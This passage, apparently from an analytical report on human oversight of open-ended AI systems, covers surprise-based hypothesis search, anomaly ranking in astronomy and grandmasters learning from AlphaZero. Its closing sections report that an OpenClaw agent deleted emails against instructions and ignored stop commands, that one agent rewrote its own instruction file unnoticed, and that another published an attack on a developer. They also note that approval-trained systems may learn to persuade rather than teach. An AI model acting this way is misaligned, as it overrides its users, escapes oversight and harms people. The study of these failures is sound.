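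| Surprising | It changes what the observer believed | The busiest day is Wednesday, when everyone had assumed Monday | Importance, if staffing is already adequate |
| Interesting | The observer thinks it worth pursuing | The gaps between visits follow an unusually neat curve | Importance, if it makes no difference to anyone's care |
| Important | It has large consequences, whether or not anyone notices | A common painkiller harms some patients' kidneys, as doctors had suspected | Rarity and surprise |

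A program can measure rarity from the artefacts alone. Measuring surprise also requires information about what an observer believed beforehand, and measuring interest requires a person's choices or a model of them. Importance is the hardest to measure because it depends on consequences that may not have happened yet. Designers therefore build filters that rank artefacts by one of the other properties, hoping that the important ones come near the top. EvoMaestro similarly uses score improvement as a proxy for importance, flagging programs that score much higher than their parents.

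### Measuring surprise

Bayesian surprise is the distance between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing the evidence. An improbable observation is not enough, since a frame of television static is improbable but changes no belief about anything else. For a claim that is either true or false, let $p$ be the probability the observer gave it beforehand and $q$ the probability afterwards. The surprise is then

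$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

which statisticians call the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

Suppose a biologist is 80% sure that the fish in a lake grow faster in warm years, and a new analysis lowers this to 30%. The surprise is $0.3\ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7\ln(0.7/0.2)$, or about 0.58. If the analysis had instead raised the probability to 95%, the surprise would have been only 0.09. For a colleague whose estimate was 30% both before and after seeing the analysis, the surprise would be zero.

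*AutoDiscovery* applies this to a language model's beliefs. The system asks the model several times whether a hypothesis is true, first without any results and then with the results of an experiment. It treats the share of "true" answers as evidence about how strongly the model believes the hypothesis. If the model answers "true" $k$ times out of $n$ before the experiment and $k'$ times out of $n$ after it, its average belief is

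$$\frac{1+k}{2+n} \quad\text{before, and}\quad \frac{1+k+k'}{2+2n} \quad\text{after.}$$

The extra 1 and 2 stop a few unanimous answers from counting as certainty. The full method puts a beta probability distribution around each average and measures the distance between the two distributions. It records a surprise only if the average also crosses 50%, which means the model's judgment of the hypothesis switches from more likely true to more likely false, or the reverse. The table applies these formulas to three invented cases with ten answers each time.

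| "True" answers before | "True" answers after | Average belief before | Average belief after | Bayesian surprise | Recorded as a surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 75% | 45% | 2.43 | yes |
| 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 75% | 86% | 0.58 | no |
| 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 92% | 59% | 3.89 | no |

The model whose answers were unanimous at first changed its beliefs the most, yet the system records no surprise because the ten earlier answers still outweigh the evidence. If all ten answers were "true" before the experiment, all ten must be "false" afterwards for the change to count as a surprise. A language model may well reverse all ten answers when the results are clear. But when the results are only fairly strong, the rule excludes challenges to the model's firmest beliefs, which an operator might particularly want to hear about.

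### Searching for surprising hypotheses

Given a dataset, AutoDiscovery uses one language-model agent to propose an experiment, another to state a hypothesis about its outcome, and a third to write the code. Other agents interpret the output and check whether the experiment tested the hypothesis. Each hypothesis becomes a node in a tree, and the model receives the earlier results on the same branch when it proposes the next hypothesis.

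The system has to choose between branches that have already produced surprises and branches it has hardly tried. It gives each hypothesis $H$ the score

$$\frac{\text{surprises on the branch from } H}{N(H)} + C\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\text{parent})}{N(H)}}$$

where $N$ counts visits and $C$ sets how much the system favours exploration. Suppose one branch has had 40 visits and 10 surprises, and another 5 visits and 1 surprise. With $C = 1$, the first scores $0.25 + 0.44 = 0.69$ and the second $0.20 + 1.23 = 1.43$, so the system tries the second. If $C$ were 0, it would stay with the first. The search counts surprises without regard to their size, so a narrow change of mind earns as much as a dramatic one.

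On 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and behavioural science, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, this search found 5 to 29% more surprises than simpler ways of exploring, and it did best on 17 of the datasets. The model, GPT-4o, is old by now, but these results concern the search method, and every method compared used the same model.

The researchers then tested whether what surprised the model also surprised people. They ran the search with four different rewards on four datasets, and three people with a master's degree or PhD in a technical field rated each hypothesis. The table gives the average ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1.

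| What the search rewarded | Surprising to people | Interesting to people | Useful to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| The model's answer when asked if it was surprised | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| The model's judgement of interest | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| The model's judgement of usefulness | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

Measuring a change in the model's answers worked far better than asking the model whether it was surprised. The result held up among raters who knew the subject well, at 0.62. (The number of hypotheses is less clear, since *AutoDiscovery* gives it both as 1,620 and as more than 500.)

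In the other two columns, people rated the hypotheses that surprised them no more interesting or useful than the rest. *AutoDiscovery* takes this as a sign that interest and usefulness are too subjective to make good rewards. The ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the raters found most competent analyses of real data fairly interesting. Either way, about three quarters of the hypotheses meet this standard, so it gives little help to an operator who can read 100 of them. Bayesian surprise narrows the list, but this study gives no evidence that it favours useful results.

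A search for surprise also tends to collect mistakes, since a faulty analysis can contradict a sound belief. Two people checked 175 of the system's experiments on one dataset and found about 98% of them valid and correctly carried out. Those experiments came from the search as a whole, so the error rate among the surprises, which are the results people would be shown, could be considerably higher than 2%. For example, if 2% of all analyses were wrong and every wrong one produced a surprise, errors would make up about 17% of the surprises if 10% of the sound analyses were also surprising, and about two thirds if only 1% were.

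### Rankings that learn from a person's scores

Like people who direct open-ended systems, astronomers must find a few unexpected items among hundreds of thousands that nobody can inspect one by one, and they have more experience than most at doing so. Ranking astronomical objects by rarity is a start, but the top of the list is often full of camera faults and satellite or asteroid trails.

*Astronomaly* (2020) describes a system that learns which unusual astronomical objects a user cares about. The system first represents each object as a list of numbers describing features such as a galaxy's shape or the rhythm of a star's changes in brightness. By default, an algorithm called an isolation forest then repeatedly splits the objects at random and gives high anomaly scores to those that end up alone after only a few splits. The user rates some of the highest-scoring objects from 0 to 5 for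 relevance. A second model learns to predict these ratings for objects the user hasn't seen, and the system combines its predictions with the anomaly scores to rerank the objects.

*Finding radio transients with anomaly detection and active learning* (2024) explains that a prediction counts more when the object is more similar to ones the user has rated. Suppose two satellite trails have anomaly scores of 90 and 85, and a strange smudge has 70. The user gives the first trail a 0. The second trail closely resembles it, so its score drops sharply. The smudge resembles nothing the user has rated, so it keeps its 70 and moves to the top of the list. The system can learn to ignore satellite trails without learning to ignore everything unfamiliar.

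However, the adjustment can only lower an object's anomaly score. A high rating leaves the score unchanged, so an important object that looks ordinary can rise in the ranking only when the objects above it fall.

Two newer systems give the user's ratings more influence. Protege, an extension of Astronomaly, predicts relevance directly, without needing an anomaly score. It also estimates how uncertain each prediction is, then shows the user some objects with high predicted relevance and others whose relevance is uncertain. PineForest keeps the isolation forest but replaces the trees in it that are worst at separating objects the user has marked as anomalies from those marked as regular.

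### What 100 labels can find

In *Comparing Active Anomaly Detection Frameworks*, Sreejith and Nichol (2026) gave all three systems the same data and 100 labels each. One test was a search for stars that vary in brightness among 430,431 records from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey of the changing sky. The other was a search for merging or disturbed galaxies among 283,354 images from the Euclid space telescope. The systems updated their rankings after every label. Sreejith and Nichol then stopped the training and classified the next 100 objects that each system recommended.

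| System | Variable stars, first 100 | Variable stars, next 100 | Disturbed galaxies, first 100 | Disturbed galaxies, next 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protege | 83 | 86 | 19 | 22 |
| PineForest | 78 | 56 | 70 | 43 |
| Astronomaly | 38 | 3 | 29 | 23 |

In each test, a hundred labels, covering less than a thousandth of the objects, were enough for a good ranking, but a different system produced it each time. Protege did best on the stars and worst on the galaxies. Astronomaly did poorly on the stars even after training, when 97 of its next 100 recommendations were faults in the data. An operator with a new kind of artefact could not know in advance which system to use.

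The experiments did not compare the systems with random selection, so they don't show how much any system improved on chance. They also used familiar targets. Sreejith and Nichol chose disturbed galaxies, partly because there were enough of them to allow a comparison, so their test measures how quickly a ranking learns a known interest. It is harder to test whether a system can find something that no one has named.

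A longer search came closer to that. One of the two astronomers inspected 10,000 Euclid images, which would take about 14 hours at five seconds each. Protege selected the first 1,800 before it ran out of memory on their laptop, and PineForest used those labels to select the other 8,200. The astronomer made up categories along the way instead of deciding beforehand what kinds of object to look for. The search produced 799 unusual objects, or about 8% of the images.

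After a second inspection by both astronomers, these included 202 ring galaxies and 29 possible gravitational lenses, in which the gravity of one galaxy bends the light of another behind it. All 12 convincing lenses were already known, so they were not discoveries, but they are good evidence that the ranking could find important objects. Nine of the 17 less certain ones were not in any of the published Euclid lens catalogues the astronomers searched.

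The ring galaxies are a better example of what a narrow filter can miss. Earlier searches for gravitational lenses in the same Euclid data also found rings, but mostly treated them as false positives because they can look like lenses. Sreejith and Nichol know of no earlier catalogue of ring galaxies from these data.

A ranking trained on people's ratings can also reproduce their caution. In the survey by Codreanu and colleagues, about half said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If the same caution shapes the ratings that train a filter, the filter will gradually rank unexpected results lower. Protege offers partial protection because it shows some objects for which its predictions are uncertain, but the user can still rate those objects low.

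### What a ranking hides

A good ranking saves so much reading that people can easily overlook what it omits. Suppose a system has produced 10,000 artefacts, of which 20 are important, and a person can read 100. If they choose 100 at random, they will find $100 \times 20/10{,}000 = 0.2$ important artefacts on average, and about four times out of five they will find none. If they instead read the top 100 of a ranking that places half of the important artefacts there, they will find 10, which is 50 times as many, but will still miss the other 10.

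The person now has 10 important results and no sign that another 10 exist. A natural precaution is to read a few of the 9,900 rejected artefacts, chosen at random. Ten such checks would find

$$10 \times \frac{10}{9{,}900} \approx 0.01$$

important artefacts on average, so about 99 times out of 100 they find nothing. If the ranking had been useless and had left all 20 important artefacts in the rejected pile, ten checks would still find nothing about 98% of the time. The checks therefore can't distinguish a ranking that caught half of the important artefacts from one that caught none. For a 95% chance of finding even one of the 10 that it missed, the person would have to read about 2,560 rejected artefacts, more than 25 times the whole budget.

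Random checks are still useful for finding common mistakes. If the filter had rejected 2,000 moderately useful artefacts, ten checks would find about two of them. But the most valuable results of an open-ended search are likely to be rare, so random checks would probably miss them.

Some filtering also happens before ranking. Sreejith and Nichol first removed 43,288 images, about 13% of those left after their initial quality checks, mainly because a classifier trained on examples of faults had marked them as faulty. This was necessary because faults would otherwise have dominated the search. But a classifier trained only on known objects and faults may well mark a new kind of object as faulty. The check that Sreejith and Nichol describe looked for faults that remained in the data, so it cannot show how many real objects the classifier removed.

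### Better checks than reading at random

Alternatively, the operator can plant artefacts already known to be important as test cases and check where the filter ranks them. A program can do this check, so it uses none of the reading budget. If 10 out of 20 planted artefacts reach the top 100, the filter probably catches between about 27% and 73% of important artefacts like them. This range is wide, but far more informative than ten random checks that find nothing.

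Sreejith and Nichol ran a very similar test with RR Lyrae stars, which pulsate regularly. They gave each system 15 of these stars as examples and then 100 more labels, and tracked the rankings of 50 others that they had held back. The table shows how many of the 50 were in the top 100 before and after.

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| PineForest | 29 | 49 |
| Protege | 2 | 48 |
| Astronomaly | 2 | 3 |

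This check identified the ranking that had failed to learn. An operator who saw only Astronomaly's list might have concluded that the data contained few such stars.

However, the hidden stars belonged to the same class as the examples, so the test measured whether each system could find more of what it had been shown. A stricter test would hide a whole category. For instance, an operator could remove every ring galaxy from the labels, train the ranking on other unusual galaxies, and count how many ring galaxies still reached the top. Even then, people can only hide kinds of artefact they already know to be important.

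Operators can also compare judges that work in different ways. In the galaxy test, only 10 objects appeared in the first 100 of all three systems, and nine of those were disturbed galaxies. Agreement was a good sign that an object was relevant, but an operator who looked only at the objects on all three lists would have missed most of the 70 that PineForest found. To find what one judge misses, it makes more sense to look at objects that another judge ranks highly and the first does not.

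The overlap between two judges' lists can also help estimate how many important artefacts both missed. Ecologists similarly estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose one judge lists 10 important artefacts and another lists 8, with 4 on both lists. The second judge found 4 of the first judge's 10, or 40%. If it also found 40% of all the important artefacts, there are $8/0.4 = 20$ in total. Together, the lists contain 14 different artefacts, so both judges missed 6.

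This estimate assumes that the judges make mistakes independently. Two language models trained on much the same text may overlook the same things, which makes the overlap large and the estimate of what remains too low. Models that agree with people about what is interesting may also miss what people miss. Sreejith and Nichol compared their systems' lists but did not use the overlap to estimate how many objects all three had missed.

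Sampling by cluster spreads the checks over different kinds of artefact. Suppose a program sorts the 9,900 rejected artefacts into 50 groups by similarity, and the 10 important ones are all in a group of 60. Reading one artefact at random from each group has a 17% chance of finding an important one, compared with about 5% for reading 50 at random from the whole set. If the important artefacts formed their own group, sampling by cluster would certainly find one. If they were scattered evenly across all the groups, it would hardly help. These figures are calculated from a hypothetical example, not measured in an experiment, and they depend on whether the program groups artefacts by a difference that matters.

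AutoDiscovery uses clustering for a simpler purpose, to remove duplicates. It groups hypotheses with similar wording and uses a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. When people checked 120 pairs from the same groups, they agreed that about 91% were duplicates. Removing duplicates saves a reader from reading the same finding repeatedly, but in the other 9% of pairs, someone who read only one hypothesis would have missed a different one. The evaluation did not measure whether reading one hypothesis from each group uncovers discoveries that a ranking had missed.

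Part of the budget should also go to reexamining objects that have already been classified. On closer inspection, Sreejith and Nichol moved five objects from their list of possible lenses to the ring galaxies and four from the ring galaxies to the possible lenses. Two of those four were among the nine lens candidates missing from the published catalogues. The ranking had put both in front of an astronomer, who at first took them for ring galaxies.

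## Whether people can understand what they are shown

The astronomer misjudged two possible gravitational lenses as ring galaxies despite having the right images on the screen. Someone directing an open-ended system can similarly misjudge what it produces and pass the error back to it as feedback. Hughes and colleagues therefore argue that people must at least partly understand the significance of new artefacts before they can give informed direction.

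Suppose a person compares pairs of programs, picks the better one whenever they understand both, and guesses otherwise. If they understand 20% of the pairs, they will be right about 60% of the time. A preference model can average out random guesses if it gets enough answers. But people who don't understand two programs may favour the shorter one, or the one with tidier comments. The model will then learn that preference, and more answers will reinforce it.

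A system can also stop being open-ended for people who no longer understand its artefacts, because the definition requires that earlier artefacts help the observer predict later ones. In an example from Hughes and colleagues, a person reads increasingly complex Wikipedia articles until their memory is full and they start to forget earlier ones. Once they have forgotten what a derivative is, an article on the chain rule becomes harder to follow. A proxy observer with a larger memory could keep learning past this point, so an operator who relied on its measurements would not notice that people could no longer follow the artefacts.

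### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers a direct test of whether people can catch up with an AI system. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked inside the program for ideas that people did not have, then tried to teach them to four grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

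They defined a concept as a direction in the program's internal activity, the long list of numbers that its neural network computes for each position. Before it moves, AlphaZero explores many possible continuations and settles on one. If a concept explains that choice, it should be more strongly present along the chosen line of play than along a rejected one. Schut and colleagues therefore looked for the simplest vector $v$ that satisfies this condition at every step $t$:

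$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{for all } t \le T$$

Here $z_t^{+}$ is the network's activity after $t$ moves of the chosen line, and $z_t^{-}$ is its activity at the same point in the rejected line. Minimising $\|v\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values in $v$, favours vectors that use few of the numbers. (A vector of zeros satisfies the condition as written, so the search has to exclude it.)

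In a simplified example, the activity consists of only three numbers. After one move it is (5, 2, 7) in the chosen line and (5, 6, 3) in the rejected one, and after two moves it is (1, 4, 8) and (6, 4, 2). Only the third number is higher in the chosen line both times, so a vector that picks out just that number is a candidate concept. The real network layer has 16,384 numbers, and Schut and colleagues compared each chosen line with several rejected ones to reduce the chance of a coincidence.

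This produced many vectors, including some for familiar ideas and some that applied to only one position. To find advanced ideas, Schut and colleagues had used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, chose different moves. They then applied two filters.

The first filter was teachability. The researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating a concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. A concept passed if this training improved play on the test positions more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This removed 97.6% of the concepts.

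The second filter tested for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activity on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its vector more accurately from the AlphaZero positions. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 18 in every 1,000 passed both filters. Because the novelty filter compares a concept with what people play rather than what they know, it may pass an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get the chance to use.

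One surviving concept involved quiet moves that prepare an unusual sacrifice. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move by the opponent, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move leaves the opponent's king exposed, so in one continuation AlphaZero can give up its queen for a bishop and a knight and come out ahead, whereas the same position is lost without the pawn move.

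The grandmasters had all held world championship titles. Each one first solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's continuations for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
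| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weak. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If every concept whose score changed had been equally likely to go up or down, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. However, the standard error for those 13 results cannot be below about 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

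The study also reports no control group, such as grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's play on unrelated concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the first round may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They think this is less likely with players who routinely look for such moves, and they present the study as a proof of concept.

The scores may also understate what the players learned. According to an earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments on the final puzzles and then chose a different one. That version also describes a failure to teach a concept that involved giving up material for space. A grandmaster found the right move in one puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in another afterwards.

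These players were among the best in the world, and the concepts they learned had already passed a test of whether they could be taught. The result therefore suggests that experts can learn some of what a superhuman system has discovered, but it doesn't show how much. An operator with ordinary skills might learn far less from the same examples.

### Go players after AlphaGo

Professional Go provides a much larger sample, though without a controlled experiment. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. They covered the first 60 moves of each game and used KataGo, a superhuman program, to judge every move:

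$$\text{quality} = 100 - (\text{win rate after KataGo's move} - \text{win rate after the human move})$$

If the move chosen by the Go program KataGo gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player's move scores 97. By this measure, professional play changed little for 66 years, then improved markedly after AlphaGo beat a world champion in 2016 and superhuman programs became available the following year.

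Players also began to depart from previously played sequences earlier in the game. Shin and colleagues identified the first move in each game that created a new sequence. Before the superhuman programs appeared, these novel moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, after adjustment for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards the gap was only 0.09 points, though novel moves were still no better than familiar ones on average. Shin and colleagues leave open whether greater novelty caused the improvement.

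They also checked whether players had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage almost every game has reached a position new to the records. Players also responded better when opponents had just not played KataGo's preferred move. Memorising exact sequences can't explain these gains, but players could still have learned general habits from the programs without being able to say why those habits work.

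*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a steep rise since 2017 in how often Go players choose the same move as a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, and suggests that people may be copying the program's solutions and passing them on. This is compatible with the increase in novelty, since players can abandon old openings and still converge on the moves that programs play.

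*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that provides something like the missing control group. Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. Military service may have limited their practice in other ways, but the comparison makes a general trend in Go a less likely explanation for the improvement. The same article cites evidence that the improvement levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years, and that younger players gained considerably more. The plateau could mean that people had learned most of what they could from the programs, or that professionals had little left to gain in the opening.

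In both games, people had unusually good conditions for learning. They could see which move a program rated best and an estimate of how much worse their own move was, and they could test the idea in a game with a clear winner. Most artefacts of an open-ended system come with no such estimate.

### Proofs that people have not absorbed

In mathematics, a computer can confirm that a proof is correct even if nobody understands why it works. AI systems now solve major open problems in many branches of the subject. Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the discipline's highest awards, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett reported in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that the declaration appeared a week after AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems.

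The medallists accept that AI can solve such problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. When people solved a famous problem, the solution usually introduced new methods. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those methods, ideally until students could learn them from a textbook. The medallists say that companies often rush to announce AI solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly citing earlier work. They fear that ideas from AI will never become part of mathematics unless people are willing to develop them.

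People can learn something from a problem without solving it. *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026) gives an example from the childhood of Gowers, himself a Fields medallist, who tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem when he was about 11. He failed, but he noticed a pattern in the gaps between cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which in turn differ by 6. For $n$th powers, taking differences $n$ times always gives the constant $n!$, which is 6 for cubes. If a machine had given him a proof of the theorem, it would have answered his question, but he might not have found this pattern.

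*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), published in Proofs and Prompts, contains replies by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, and Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Nguyen agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for instance, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. He expects that mathematicians may have to interpret machine proofs in groups, and thinks this could help them decide what is worth understanding.

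Doğan shares the medallists' view of understanding but puts more of the blame on the mathematics profession. Universities judge researchers by the papers they publish, so he finds it strange to complain when machines become very good at producing results. He thinks the medallists missed a chance to call for a different way of rewarding researchers.

Nguyen's point about undigested theorems holds for people who only want to use a result, since a mathematician can cite a theorem without knowing its proof. But someone directing a search needs some idea of why the last method worked and where else it might apply, which a certificate of correctness doesn't provide. Nguyen and the medallists both expect people to have to interpret what the machines produce. They disagree about whether enough mathematicians will want to do this work and be able to keep up.

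### Explanations that persuade

The simplest remedy is to have the system explain its artefacts in words. Schut and colleagues deliberately showed the grandmasters only lines of play, partly because written explanations can fail. They point out that any description in ordinary language will make a new concept sound like an old one, since the words already refer to existing ideas. Even while looking at the examples, they found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for one concept had in common.

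An explanation can also convince people without being right. Schut and colleagues cite research showing that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly influenced a model's decision, can be provably wrong, and that people may read what they expect into them. The reviewers who assumed that untested AI research ideas would work made a related mistake. The system behind those ideas had not been trained to win them over, but a system rewarded for approval has an incentive to persuade its reviewers.

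Suppose 80% of a system's explanations are correct, and people accept 90% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. About 8% of the accepted explanations are then wrong. If training for approval makes the wrong ones more convincing, so that people accept 60% of them, that share rises to about 14%. The overall acceptance rate also rises, from 78% to 84%, so an operator who tracked only approval would think the explanations had improved.

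### Looking inside the system

Interpretability research studies a model's internal workings, so it does not rely on the model's own account. Hughes and colleagues warn that applying current methods to each new domain would take formidable effort. They hope that automated interpretability, in which AI systems write the explanations, could keep pace with increasingly complex artefacts. But a tool that could explain anything an open-ended system produced would have to be a universal explainer, which they call a sizeable challenge.

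The chess study gives some evidence for a narrow version of this claim. Schut and colleagues first tested their method on concepts people had already labelled. At the layer they used to find new concepts, the vectors ordered new comparisons correctly 99% of the time for individual chess pieces, 92% for strategic themes and 76% for concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program. Strengthening a strategic theme's vector inside AlphaZero could improve the program's performance on puzzles with that theme, which suggests that the vectors capture something the network uses to choose a move.

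The first of these tests needs labelled examples, which don't exist for a new concept, so Schut and colleagues mapped how new concepts relate to known ones. The concept behind the queen sacrifice, for example, was linked to gaining space and recapturing pieces. These links give a person somewhere to start, but may leave out whatever is new about the concept.

### Smaller steps

Another option is to limit how much more complex each artefact may be than earlier ones. Hughes and colleagues describe how this happens in POET, a system that evolves simulated terrains together with agents that learn to cross them. Each change to a terrain is small, so its ancestors are a good guide to its current features. They argue this from the system's design, not from tests of whether people could follow it.

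A limit on complexity requires a way to measure it, and the obvious measures can mislead. AlphaZero's bishop move looked no more complicated than the grandmaster's, because the difficulty lay in the continuations it made possible. Similarly, a cap on proof length would allow a short proof that rests on an unfamiliar idea. Small steps can also add up to something too large to understand. A specialist may be able to follow each paper in the classification of finite simple groups, but nobody can hold the whole proof in mind.

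Limiting the search to artefacts that people can understand now would also remove some that they could have understood later. It is safer to let the search run ahead and use the limit only to decide the order in which people see its results, much as a textbook orders its material. People would then be directing a system that had already moved past the results they were seeing, but the search would not lose stepping stones just because they were hard to explain.

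### Rewarding a system for teaching

Hughes and colleagues also suggest designing open-ended systems whose goal is to teach their observers. The reward should depend on what people can do after a lesson, because a system rewarded for approval can learn to persuade people instead of teaching them. The teachability filter already measures what a machine student can do after a lesson. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, the student played a concept's positions as well as a version of AlphaZero that had trained by self-play for 10,000 to 250,000 iterations. For people, the closest evidence is the grandmasters' rise from 25% to 47%.

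In chess, an operator can check a person's understanding by comparing their moves with AlphaZero's, but a search without an objective has no such set of correct answers. The operator could instead test whether the system's explanations help people make correct predictions. After explaining a new program, for instance, the system could show a person two altered versions, ask which will run faster, and then run both. After explaining a theorem, it could ask which of several related statements are true and have a proof checker settle those it can. A persuasive but wrong explanation should lead to wrong predictions, provided the system doesn't choose the test questions itself.

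Such tests take up a lot of participants' time. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement as large as the grandmasters', an experimenter would need about 75 answers from people who had the lesson and 75 from people who had a different one, even if every answer were independent. That is too many to collect for every artefact, but collecting them may be feasible to check a method of explanation that the system will use thousands of times.

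If artefacts survive only when people learn from them quickly, the search will favour small variations on what people already know. An operator can avoid this by using speed of learning to reward explanations, but not to decide which artefacts stay in the archive, so that an artefact nobody understands yet can still have descendants.

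## How guidance fails as the system changes

Even guidance from people who understand a system's artefacts can go out of date, because the system goes on to make things unlike those they judged. Sheth and colleagues state the problem formally. Write $h(A)$ for the harm that an artefact $A$ does and $M_t$ for what an observer has learned from the first $t$ artefacts. The observer's estimate of the risk from $A$ is then

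$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t]$$

and $A$ counts as acceptably safe if this estimate is no higher than a limit $\epsilon$. A safety judgement fails over time if

$$R_t(A_j) \le \epsilon < R_t(A_k) \quad\text{for some } j \text{ and } k \text{ with } t < j < k$$

In words, one future artefact is within the limit and a later one exceeds it.

Suppose a system writes scripts that tidy the files on a shared computer. Its operator measures harm in hours of repair work and accepts an expected harm of up to 1 hour per script. The table gives invented estimates.

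| When the operator makes the estimate | Script 20 | Script 100 | Script 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 scripts | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| After 90 scripts | already run | 2 | 5 |

After 10 scripts, the operator expects scripts 20 and 100 to be safe enough, but not script 500. This is the failure the formula describes. Approving the whole system because script 20 looks safe would be a mistake, but the operator can avoid it because they already have reason to doubt script 500. Script 100 is a harder case because it looked safe at first. By the time the system has written 90 scripts, those scripts have started changing who can open which files, and the estimate for script 100 rises to 2 hours. The formula doesn't cover this case because it holds the observer's knowledge fixed at time $t$. An approval therefore needs an expiry date, after which the operator estimates the risk again.

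The formula defines a failure but doesn't prove that every open-ended system will fail that way. Novelty makes later artefacts harder to predict, but not necessarily more harmful, and a system that drew novel pictures forever might never exceed the limit. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel formula, about alignment with human values, does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

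Limiting the risk from each artefact doesn't limit the total risk. If each artefact has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing serious harm, there is about a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 artefacts will do so. In an endless search, the total risk stays bounded only if the risk per artefact falls towards zero fast enough.

### Lost and overwritten instructions

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs around the clock on its user's computer, where it can read email, run commands and edit files. It runs long enough to lose track of its user's instructions, though it is not fully open-ended. In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, connected it to her inbox and asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in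 which the agent condenses earlier parts of the conversation to fit the model's limited context. By her account, in posts reproduced by Willison (2026), the agent lost her instruction during compaction and began deleting emails. She sent three messages telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

Later records disagree about the damage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes an attempt to delete emails, while an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds were deleted. The posts that Willison reproduces give no number. The diagnosis of compaction is Yue's own. It would explain why the agent lost the first instruction, but not why it did not follow the messages she had just sent. The test inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so it could not have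 revealed the problem.

An obvious fix is to store the instruction somewhere that compaction doesn't reach. According to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, OpenClaw automatically inserts certain text files into the model's prompt, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's character. Instructions in these files survive compaction, but the agent can overwrite them. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an agent scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own SOUL.md and that nobody noticed for two weeks. This is weaker evidence than Yue's posts because the report comes from a post by a vendor, CrewClaw, and no first-hand account appears to be public.

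*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13 OpenClaw agents were denied permission to change SOUL.md, their personality file, to prevent personality drift. The paper credits a software maintainer, Shambaugh, with documenting this kind of drift. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he describes how an agent publicly attacked him after he rejected its code. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer*, the agent's operator said that he neither initiated the attack nor read it before publication. He left the agent running for six days afterwards. The case shows what can happen with very little supervision, but the attack alone doesn't establish drift, since it could also have followed from the personality file as the operator first wrote it.

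### Agents that drift as they rewrite themselves

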